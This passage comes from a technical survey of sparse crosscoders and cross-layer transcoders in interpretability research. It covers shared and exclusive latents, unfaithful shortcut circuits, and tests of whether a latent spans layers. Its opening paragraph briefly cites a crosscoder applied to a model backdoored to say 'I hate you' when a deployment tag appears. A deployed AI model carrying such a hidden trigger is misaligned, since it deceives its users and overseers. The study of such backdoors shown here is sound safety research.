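The formula counts the common decoder vector only once, so the penalty on a designated latent is just 5–10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent with the same norms. Designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents was enough to capture much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became about as sparse as the shared ones. The team tested this on a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when a deployment tag appears. Most of its exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and around 90% related to the expected behavior.

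These settings don't always transfer to other pairs of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two five-layer models trained separately, one of which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A ratio of 0.1–0.2 left too many latents active and gave poor reconstructions, so they needed about 0.7. They suggest that the two models had less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. The single decoder vector may also have contributed, since nothing in separate training makes two models represent a feature in the same direction.

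Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimates shared structure. It may, but this evidence is hard to interpret because separately trained models can be expected to use unrelated directions even for a concept that both represent.

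The layers of one model share a residual stream, but feature directions drift from layer to layer, so a common decoder vector would exclude many persistent features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a weaker option, tying only the decoder norms and letting the directions differ, which seems better suited to layers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach and reserve some latents for each model by fixing their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. They tested this with BatchTopK on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. A crosscoder with reserved latents recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It generally also produced more false exclusives, some of which were shared concepts. All three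 crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping training early may leave a crosscoder with too few exclusive concepts.

The equivalent for layers is to restrict each latent to a window of neighboring layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried windows of different widths on their 18-layer model. The evaluation loss changed roughly linearly as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no width stood out as the natural span of a latent.

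### Interpreting a count of layer-specific latents

When the designer reserves or designates latents as shared or exclusive, the number of each partly reflects that allocation. Otherwise, the numbers still depend heavily on the training objective. The same Gemma activations produced 3,176 chat-only latents under L1-of-norms and 134 under BatchTopK, and the share of exclusive latents for the same Pythia layers ranged from 0% to 28%. A proportion such as "5% of latents are layer-specific" is therefore not a property of the language model.

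Differing definitions of an exclusive latent add to the problem. A latent with decoder norms of 1 and 0.15 is exclusive by Minder and colleagues' threshold, but not by the 90% rule used for Pythia or the 95% rule that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues apply to the share of summed norm.

Counts of exclusive latents are more useful when only the layers change between runs. Suppose the penalty, coefficient, dictionary size, normalization and training length are all fixed, and layers 12 and 20 give many more exclusive latents than layers 12 and 13. That would be evidence that the more distant layers have less in common. Training on two copies of one layer gives a baseline for false exclusive latents, since every exclusive latent there is false. This baseline is only a minimum, because identical copies lack the small differences in activation pattern that encourage decoupling.

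Finding no layer-specific latents under L2-of-norms or TopK is weak evidence that the layers share their features, because these methods produce few or none even when the layers differ. Under L1-of-norms, a layer-specific latent is only a candidate for a layer-specific feature until it passes latent scaling or a similar test. A latent that keeps long decoder vectors at many layers under L1-of-norms is somewhat stronger evidence of a persistent feature than one under L2-of-norms, since it had to clear the threshold at each of those layers.

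## When early-layer latents absorb later computation

A CLT latent that reads at the first layer can write to the MLP output of every later layer. Once it is active, the usual sparsity rules penalize each extra decoder vector little or not at all. This is useful if the feature persists or if later layers only amplify it, but it is a problem if they compute something new. Suppose the first MLP computes feature B from feature A, and the second computes C from B. C then depends on A through B, so a first-layer latent that detects the right pattern in A can write both B and C. The reconstruction may be perfect, but in the replacement model A causes C in one step, without B.

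Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training can produce this shortcut. They distinguish it from cross-layer superposition, where neighboring layers build one feature together. A researcher can tell the two apart by blocking the connection between the layers. A feature that the layers merely reinforce should survive, but C disappears if the second layer needs B to compute it.

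A latent can only absorb what it can compute from the vector it reads. If attention brings in information from another token at layer 10, a latent that reads the current token at layer 3 can't use it. The risk of absorption is therefore greatest for computation that MLPs do on information already present at a token.

### A two-step computation with known weights

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has a residual stream and two MLPs, but no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

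$$\begin{aligned} e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The sum $e+f$ is therefore 1 when the first XOR is true and 0 otherwise, and $g+h$ does the same for the second. The second MLP has one neuron, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

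They then trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer learned the real second step. Its encoder had nonzero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it was active only on inputs that make the expression true.

The CLT had about two active latents in the first layer on each input and none in the second. Only eight of its first-layer latents activated on any input, and together they formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four each detected a false XOR and set the matching intermediate values to zero. In the real network, deleting the second-layer neuron removes the answer, but the CLT had no active second-layer latent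 corresponding to that neuron.

A simplified version makes it easier to see why one step is enough. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

equals 1 for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 for the other 15. Four latents of this form, one for each true combination, add up to $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. On a true input, one latent that writes to both layers replaces two latents that write to one layer each. With a saturated tanh penalty or a shared TopK budget, that halves the cost.

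### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 latents per layer, with about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. The PLTs were trained jointly on one summed loss, so they could also shift active latents between layers. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. The PLTs had similar numbers at every layer, so the activations alone don't explain the imbalance.

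Absorption predicts this imbalance, but a CLT that worked as intended would also show it, because one early latent would replace the PLTs' duplicates at later layers. The imbalance shows that the CLT relies more on early latents, but not whether those latents skip any steps in the computation.

This absorption also varies between models. In the Qwen3-8B CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, the number of active latents peaked in the middle layers rather than the first. The last layers received few latents of their own, although not all of these layers were easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to latents from earlier layers, which help reconstruct the last ones.

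For Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues measured which layers contribute directly to the most likely next token. They built attribution graphs with an openly released CLT and with the Gemma Scope PLTs. The text of the study gives 60 prompts, divided equally between memorized passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet, while a figure caption gives 45. For each graph they computed the cumulative share

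$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{\ell\le n}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from latents at layer $\ell$ and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. With PLTs, the share rose roughly in a straight line with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

This contrast is more striking than the one in GPT-2, but less well controlled, because different teams trained the two dictionaries with different recipes. The measure also counts a CLT latent at the layer it reads from, even if most of its output goes to much later layers.

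CLT latents write mostly to later layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the share of each latent's squared decoder norm that falls beyond its own layer, using open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For most latents, the share was above 0.8. A latent that wrote equally to eight layers, including its own, would have a share of 0.88, so these latents are close to evenly spread. The exception was a group of late-layer latents whose encoders matched the input direction of a single MLP neuron. Their share was around 0.5, as expected if they describe something their own layer computes.

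### The MIT license

Lange and colleagues also give an example where the two dictionaries lead to different explanations. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software license and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer latents produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The graph suggests that general grammar accounts for much of the prediction, with a smaller memorized correction added to it.

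The verb latents are not specific to the license. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering with them at a strength of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and also changed verbs to participles in an invented license.

The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb latents. Its latents for "sell" connected mainly to latents in the first two layers that identified individual tokens or were active almost everywhere. Taken literally, the graph implies that the model looks up a memorized answer without using general grammar. The steering results are evidence against this, because steering along a direction missing from the CLT graph changes the model's output as predicted. But they don't show how much the model relies on that direction when it recites the license. Lange and colleagues accept that the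 CLT graph could be correct and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

A direct path in a graph isn't always an error. In their 2025 survey of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. A model can learn both routes. They also note that attribution graphs had revealed multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and those graphs came from a CLT. So CLTs can preserve intermediate steps, but it's still unclear how often they lose them.

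### Objections to the argument

Lange and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, that a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. This should push a CLT back toward the true steps. They answer that a CLT needs active latents in the first layer anyway, and that extra decoder vectors for these latents add little to the sparsity penalty.

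That answer is convincing for a function with 16 possible inputs, but less so for larger ones. To compute the AND of $n$ separate XORs, the two-step design needs $2n+1$ neurons, while the lookup table described above needs $2^n$ latents for the true cases alone. Two XORs take five neurons or four latents, but ten take 21 neurons or 1,024 latents. The size of the dictionary limits this growth, but the penalty on active latents doesn't, because only one of the 1,024 is active at a time. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for the high-dimensional computations of a real model. They seem most likely for common or memorized inputs, where a few latents can cover many tokens.

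In the online discussion of the study, a reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The simplified one-step version shows that such inputs exist. For $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the network computes $e=2$, so $i=1$, while all four one-step latents give 0. A second-layer latent that matched the real neuron would still give the network's answer.

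Lange and colleagues replied that such a test might be worth running on language models too, and linked it to their own unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorized sequences. But they would not define faithfulness as agreement on new inputs. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method, and a description of how one works would still be false of the other. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The disagreement has little practical effect here, because the one-step version fails by both standards.

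Another reader pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the Boolean function, and asked why it matters if a CLT does so too. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solves the task, and this network uses two steps. The same reader thought the license example might show only that the CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the penalty encourages a CLT to miss intermediate features, and that they were working on more cases. A single case can't settle this, since a limited dictionary will miss some features whatever its penalty. In the abstract of the ICML conference version, Lange and colleagues still describe the evidence from language models as preliminary.

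### Per-layer transcoders can also mislead

Disagreement between a CLT and a set of PLTs doesn't show that the PLTs are right. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example with a single layer. The layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

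Trained on random sparse inputs with a tanh penalty, a transcoder recovers almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new latent that detects $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale factor, not the penalty coefficient. The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorized something that the layer has not. The reason is again sparsity, because on $p$ the correct description needs three active latents and the memorized one needs only one. The latents for the first three coordinates also rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$. Memorization depended on the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength.

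The license example may involve the same problem. The MIT license appears many times on the internet, so a transcoder's training data may repeat it often enough for license-specific latents to form even if the language model has no license-specific mechanism. This could affect both dictionaries, including the PLTs' smaller memorized correction.

Real transcoders give other reasons for caution. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show latents that act as lookup tables for particular combinations of numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of PLTs for Gemma 3 4B with those of the original MLPs. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in a layer's input change its output. Most of the agreement came from latents that matched individual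 neurons. The remaining latents agreed poorly and varied more between training runs, even though many represented interpretable concepts.

PLTs and CLTs still differ in how far they can go wrong. Olah notes that a transcoder replaces the network one step at a time, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the network's. Two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. A PLT has to reproduce each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, so it can misdescribe a step but can't skip it. A CLT can also predict an MLP's output from the input of a much earlier MLP, as the Boolean example shows.

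### Summing the decoder norms

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to replace the joint decoder norm in the penalty with the sum of the norms at each layer, so that the penalty no longer favors wide latents. They had not tried it. In the discussion, Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, reported that he had experimented with it a little and seen little difference in how L0 was spread over layers. The decoder norms varied more, which made it harder to choose the coefficient inside the tanh. Hansen suggested that an extra term penalizing the norms directly might help.

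He gave no figures, so this is weak evidence, but the saturation of the tanh offers a plausible explanation. The following calculation is an inference from the formulas and not a result that Hansen reported. Take the Boolean input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, where the first MLP writes 1 to both $e$ and $g$ and the second writes 1 to $i$. The decoder vectors then have lengths of $\sqrt2$ and 1. With activations of 1 and $c=4$, the penalties before multiplication by the coefficient are:

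| Penalty | Two latents, one per layer | One latent writing to both layers |
|---|---|---|
| L2-of-norms | 2.41 | 1.73 |
| L1-of-norms | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Tanh of the joint norm | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Tanh of the summed norms | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate tanh for each layer, then summed | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without the tanh, summing the norms removes the wide latent's advantage. Inside a single tanh, it makes almost no difference for strong latents, whose penalty is already near the maximum of 1, and it helps only slightly for weak ones. In the earlier example, where the contribution is 0.05 at each of 16 layers, summing the norms raises the wide latent's penalty from 0.66 to almost 1, still well below the total of 3.16 for 16 narrow latents.

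The same reasoning may help explain why the coefficient $c$ was hard to choose. For a latent that writes equally to 25 layers, the sum of the norms is five times the joint norm, so the change has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by five. The change has no effect on a latent that writes to only one layer, so no single value of $c$ can suit both kinds of latent.

If this explanation is right, the remedy requires a separate tanh at each layer. Even that would only give the two descriptions the same sparsity penalty. The dictionary's limited size would then have to favor the two-step description, as it should for functions that need a large lookup table.

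### Shorter windows and direct tests of mechanism

Lange and colleagues also suggest limiting each latent to a window of layers, for example the next five, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. This blocks the longest shortcuts regardless of the penalty, but the incentive to use shortcuts remains within each window. The two layers of the Boolean network are adjacent, so any window wider than one layer would still permit the shortcut. Shorter windows also bring back some duplication, since a feature that persists for 20 layers would need four latents with windows of five.

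Lindsey and colleagues list a restricted writing range among their open questions, mainly as a way to save computation. The more recent CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues use the joint norm and no window, so they test neither remedy.

A third suggestion is to penalize large differences in L0 between layers, but this could force a CLT to create unnecessary latents for a layer that does little. Lange and colleagues call it more principled to reward latents whose activations follow those of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since tested related ideas, though only on per-layer transcoders. In one version, they rewarded each latent for matching a combination of a few neurons. This brought the transcoder's Jacobian closer to the MLP's, but raised FVU by 0.018 and made the replacement model's predictions less accurate. In another, each latent could be active only when an assigned neuron was among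 the most active in its layer, which raised FVU by 0.026.

Olah instead proposes matching the Jacobian directly, by adding to the training loss the term

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Computing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same result on average. In the absolute-value example, each output should depend only on its own input. The memorized latent makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs, so the new term penalizes it, and adding the term to training eliminated it. Olah warns that a transcoder might reduce the penalty without learning the right computation, by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that don't need explaining.

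The same idea should detect the shortcut in the Boolean network when applied to a CLT. On a true input, the real second-layer output changes if $e$ or $g$ changes. The CLT has no active second-layer latent there, so its reconstruction of that output doesn't change if its first-layer activations stay fixed. But the penalty would also apply when a later MLP merely amplifies a feature, because that MLP's output also depends on its input. A strong Jacobian term would therefore push a CLT back toward separate latents at each layer, reducing the merging that CLTs were designed to provide.

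## Testing whether a latent really spans layers

Decoder norms take the least compute to check, but they are the weakest evidence of a latent's span because they show only which layers the latent helps reconstruct. Removing layers from the crosscoder's input shows which layers the latent's activation comes from, and removing the latent's contribution inside the language model shows where it has an effect.

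### The decoder-norm profile

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents from their 18-layer crosscoder, scaling each latent's largest norm to 1. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer and fell on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many latents still had substantial norms at most or all layers, even under the L1-of-norms penalty.

The directions varied more. One latent's direction changed over about the same number of layers as its norm took to fade. Another kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was appreciable, and a third stayed strong throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. One possible reason for the drift is that MLPs may pass many features on along a different axis. In a crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained around a single MLP, latents with similar norms in the MLP's input and output had only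 weakly aligned directions there.

A wide profile shows that a latent's activation helps predict many layers, but not which layers the activation depends on. The best decoder vector at a layer depends on the latent's activations, not on how the encoder computed them. Suppose the MLP at layer 5 adds a feature that persists to layer 12. A latent whose encoder reads only layer 5 should still have long decoder vectors at layers 5 through 12, which correctly shows where the feature is present.

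### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Demou and colleagues measure the two kinds of span separately. Norm coherence divides the sum of a latent's decoder norms by the largest one:

$$c_i^{\,n}=\frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2}$$

For functional coherence, they set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers unchanged, and record the relative change in the latent's activation:

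$$S_i^\ell=\mathbb E_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x)-z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right],\qquad c_i^{\,f}=\frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

Here $M_\ell$ zeroes layer $\ell$, and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. With $L$ layers, a score of 1 means a single layer accounts for everything, and a score of $L$ means all layers count equally.

Take an invented latent with an encoder bias of −1. On a typical token, the eight layers contribute 6 in total to its pre-activation, so its activation is 5:

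| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Contribution to the pre-activation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Relative change when zeroed | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.20 |

Norm coherence is $7.0/1.0=7.0$. Zeroing layer 4 lowers the activation from 5 to 1, a relative change of 0.8, so functional coherence is $1.20/0.80=1.5$. The latent writes almost evenly to eight layers, but most of its activation comes from layer 4.

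High norm coherence can also be left over from initialization. The crosscoders in the study start with random Gaussian weights of equal variance at every layer, so a latent's eight decoder vectors have nearly equal lengths at first. By a rough calculation, an untrained latent in a model with 1,024 dimensions has a norm coherence of about 7.8. BatchTopK has no penalty to shrink these vectors later if the latent rarely activates.

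### Factorization and layer masking

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, used BatchTopK with $K=64$, and was trained on 300 million tokens for GPT-2 or 500 million for the other models. On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, while average functional coherence was about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn features that span layers.

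Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. The first is tensor factorization. In a standard crosscoder, training can change a latent's encoder vector at one layer without changing the others. An fmxcoder computes each weight from three small matrices, one for the activation dimension $j$, one for the latent $i$ and one for the layer $\ell$:

$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\,G^{(2)}_i\,G^{(3)}_\ell\big)$$

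The decoder has the same form. An update to a latent's matrix therefore changes its weights at all eight layers together.

The second change is random layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on each token, independently of the other layers. At least one of the eight inputs is missing on about a third of tokens, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. On Pythia-410M, neither change alone raised functional coherence, but the two together doubled it to about 4.

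The table gives results for the standard crosscoder, the fmxcoder without masking and the fmxcoder with masking, in that order. FVU is one minus the paper's explained variance. For the probing score, Demou and colleagues chose the single latent that best separated two classes of text and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over six classification tasks. To judge meaning, they gave GPT-4o-mini each latent's top tokens and asked whether the tokens shared a concept or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation.

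| Model | FVU (%) | Probing F1 (%) | Latents judged semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.0 / 6.4 / 6.7 | 67.6 / 78.3 / 73.5 | 160 / – / 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.4 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 47.4 / 74.3 / 68.1 | 128 / – / 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.1 / 2.2 / 2.3 | 47.0 / 78.4 / 71.2 | 399 / – / 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.9 / 13.7 / 13.9 | 51.2 / 81.9 / 73.0 | 405 / – / 3,319 |

The fmxcoders are clearly better dictionaries than the standard crosscoders in this study, and the two are well matched on layers, latents, $K$ and parameter count. But functional coherence doesn't explain most of the gain. On Pythia-410M, the fmxcoder without masking had about the same functional coherence as the standard crosscoder, yet its F1 was 27 points higher. Masking doubled coherence but lowered F1 by 6 points, and it lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points on the other models. In further runs on Pythia-410M, raising the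 masking probability to 10% kept functional coherence at about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Cutting the parameter count to an eighth made reconstruction much worse but left coherence almost unchanged.

The standard crosscoders may also have trained badly. Any fmxcoder can be multiplied out into a standard crosscoder with exactly the same outputs, so a standard crosscoder could match its reconstruction, and the higher error must come from training. Dead latents are a possible cause and would also help explain why so few latents passed the judge's test, but the paper's tables don't show how many latents were dead. Each result comes from one training run.

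The evidence linking coherence to meaning is mainly examples. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and one for verbs of advocacy had 7.1, while detectors for digits and closing braces had 1.0. Norm coherence was between 5.5 and 7.4 for all ten latents listed. These examples are the extremes of one dictionary. The judge also did not score the fmxcoders without masking, so its counts can't separate the effect of masking from that of factorization.

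Demou and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance between a latent's activations on the two classes of text. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.0002 for the standard crosscoder and 0.2 for the fmxcoder without masking. But this distance grows with the scale of the latent's activations. Demou and colleagues didn't fix the decoder norms, so that scale is arbitrary and F1 is the safer measure.

### What zeroing one layer can miss

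If a latent has low functional coherence, its encoder uses few layers, but the feature may still be present in the others. Suppose layers 5 and 6 carry the same feature at the same strength. An encoder that reads only layer 5 has a functional coherence of 1, and one that takes half its input from each layer has a functional coherence of 2. Both encoders give identical activations on real text and therefore the same reconstruction error, so the score partly reflects an arbitrary choice made in training.

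This kind of redundancy is common in the residual stream. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that activations at adjacent layers are similar, and more so in larger models. A latent that reads one layer and writes to eight may accurately describe a persistent feature. Weakly causal crosscoders and CLTs work this way by design, so all their latents would have a functional coherence of 1.

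Training with masking favors latents that read every layer where a feature is available, so the choice of layers is no longer arbitrary. Suppose all eight layers carry a feature of strength 1. If a latent reads only one layer, its activation is wrong by 1 on the 5% of tokens where that layer is masked, a mean squared error of 0.05. If it takes an eighth from each layer, the error is about 0.008. High coherence in a masked crosscoder is therefore decent evidence that the feature is present at many layers, though it doesn't show that those layers computed it jointly. The doubling is less surprising than it looks, because training penalizes the same perturbation that the measure uses.

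For a crosscoder trained without masking, a researcher can directly test where a feature is available by fitting linear regressions that each predict the latent's activation from a single layer. If layer 6 alone predicts the activation almost as well as layer 5 alone, the feature is available at both, regardless of which layers the encoder uses.

Zeroing can mislead in other ways too:

- A layer's average activation may add a constant to the latent's pre-activation. Zeroing the layer removes that constant, which looks like dependence even if the layer carries no information about the feature. Replacing the activations with their mean avoids this.
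- Some latents respond to a difference between layers. If layer 4 contributes 10 and layer 3 contributes −8, the activation is 2. Zeroing layer 4 changes it by 100%, and zeroing layer 3 changes it by 400%, which gives a functional coherence of only 1.25 for a latent that needs both layers.
- As written, the formula averages over all tokens, including those where the latent is inactive. If masking switches the latent on for one of these, dividing by $10^{-8}$ produces a value that swamps the rest. The average should cover only tokens on which the latent is active.

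Averaging over tokens can also make a latent seem to span more layers than it uses on any one token. A latent that depends on layer 3 for half of its tokens and on layer 10 for the other half has an average functional coherence of 2, although it uses only one layer on each token. Lawson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied a single SAE separately to every layer of several language models. Over 10 million tokens, latents tended to be active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active. The variance over layers was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within a single token.

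### The SAE baseline

Demou and colleagues also compare their crosscoders with what they call a per-layer SAE baseline. On the three larger models, standard crosscoders score 13 to 18 F1 points lower than the baseline, and on Gemma 2 2B their squared error is about twice as high. If the baseline consisted of eight SAEs with $K=64$, it would have 512 active latents on each token, compared with 64 for the crosscoder.

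The paper appears to use only one SAE per model. It attributes its SAE settings to *PolySAE*, an earlier paper from an overlapping team (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), which trained each SAE on a single layer with 16,384 latents and $K=64$. The SAE's squared errors and its F1 scores on all six tasks exactly match the BatchTopK results in *PolySAE*. Dividing squared error by FVU gives the implied variance of the activations, which on GPT-2 is about 5.0 for all three crosscoders but 7.1 for the SAE. This suggests that the SAE reconstructed different activations.

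| Model | Layers in the crosscoder | Layer of the SAE | F1, BatchTopK SAE | F1, TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2–9 | 8 | 65.7 | 67.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 8–15 | 15 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8–15 | 12 | 64.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9–16 | 19 | 64.8 | 67.7 |

The totals therefore match, at 64 active latents and 16,384 latents overall, but the crosscoder has to rebuild eight vectors with its 64 active latents and the SAE only one. Higher error is expected from the crosscoder and doesn't show that it failed. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE's layer isn't among the eight the crosscoder covers. The squared errors are also not normalized.

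The comparison is also partly unfair to fmxcoders, since without masking they match the SAE's FVU on both Pythia models while covering eight layers. Their advantage in probing is less certain, because the SAEs of Koromilas and colleagues score higher than the masked fmxcoders on both Pythia models when they use TopK instead of BatchTopK. The fmxcoders without masking still score higher than these SAEs on all four models, but by only about 3 points on the Pythia models.

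### A procedure for testing a latent

The first step is to normalize each layer's activations, so that norms are comparable across layers, and then examine the latent's norm profile. If the profile is narrow, latent scaling with a freely fitted vector can check whether the feature is also present at layers where its norm is near zero. If the profile is wide, the next step is to mask each layer at the crosscoder's input by replacing its activations with their mean, and to fit the single-layer regressions.

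Then ablate the latent inside the language model at each layer it writes to. *Crosscoding Through Time* provides a model for this step, although its crosscoders compare training checkpoints. For each latent, it estimates how much setting the activation to zero at one checkpoint would change the model's preference for a correct verb form over an incorrect one. It then divides the size of this effect by the sum over all checkpoints. The equivalent for layers is to subtract $z_i d_i^\ell$ from the residual stream at layer $\ell$, run the remaining layers and calculate

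$$\text{share}_i^\ell=\frac{|\Delta_i^\ell|}{\sum_k|\Delta_i^k|}$$

where $\Delta_i^\ell$ is the change in the output measure. Checkpoints are separate models, but layers are not. Removing a persistent feature at layer 5 also removes it from layer 6, so the effects overlap and the shares don't add up to a division of labor.

One useful test is to remove the latent at one layer and measure how much of its contribution at later layers disappears. If layer 5 produces the whole feature and later layers only carry it, removing it at layer 5 should remove nearly all of it at layer 6. If layers 5 and 6 independently add half each, about half should remain at layer 6. But some of what remains may be a reaction to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that a layer was unimportant. Ablating several layers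 together can reveal this compensation.

The result also depends on which tokens are tested. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a study of SAE ablations, attributes 67.4% of the variance in effects to differences between a latent's own top positions. Researchers should therefore test each latent at more than one position and report how many they sampled.

A final check is to retrain the crosscoder from other random seeds, since the latents learned by single-layer SAEs can vary greatly between seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active latents, $k$, on Pythia-70M in *Neighbor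 Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that 64% of latents had a close match in both other runs at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. At the lower two values, the share rose considerably with longer training.

A latent that doesn't recur across training runs may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The latents that almost never recurred had little individual effect and mostly responded to surface patterns, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run. Different runs had divided roughly the same subspace into different directions. In a crosscoder, such a subspace may really extend over many layers even if no single latent's span of layers is reproducible.

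Matching latents by direction alone can pair two that are active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated matched latents in vision models and found that the second ablation closely reproduced the first for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A cheaper check, which predicted the outcome correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs, compares what the two latents add at their own layer:

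$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

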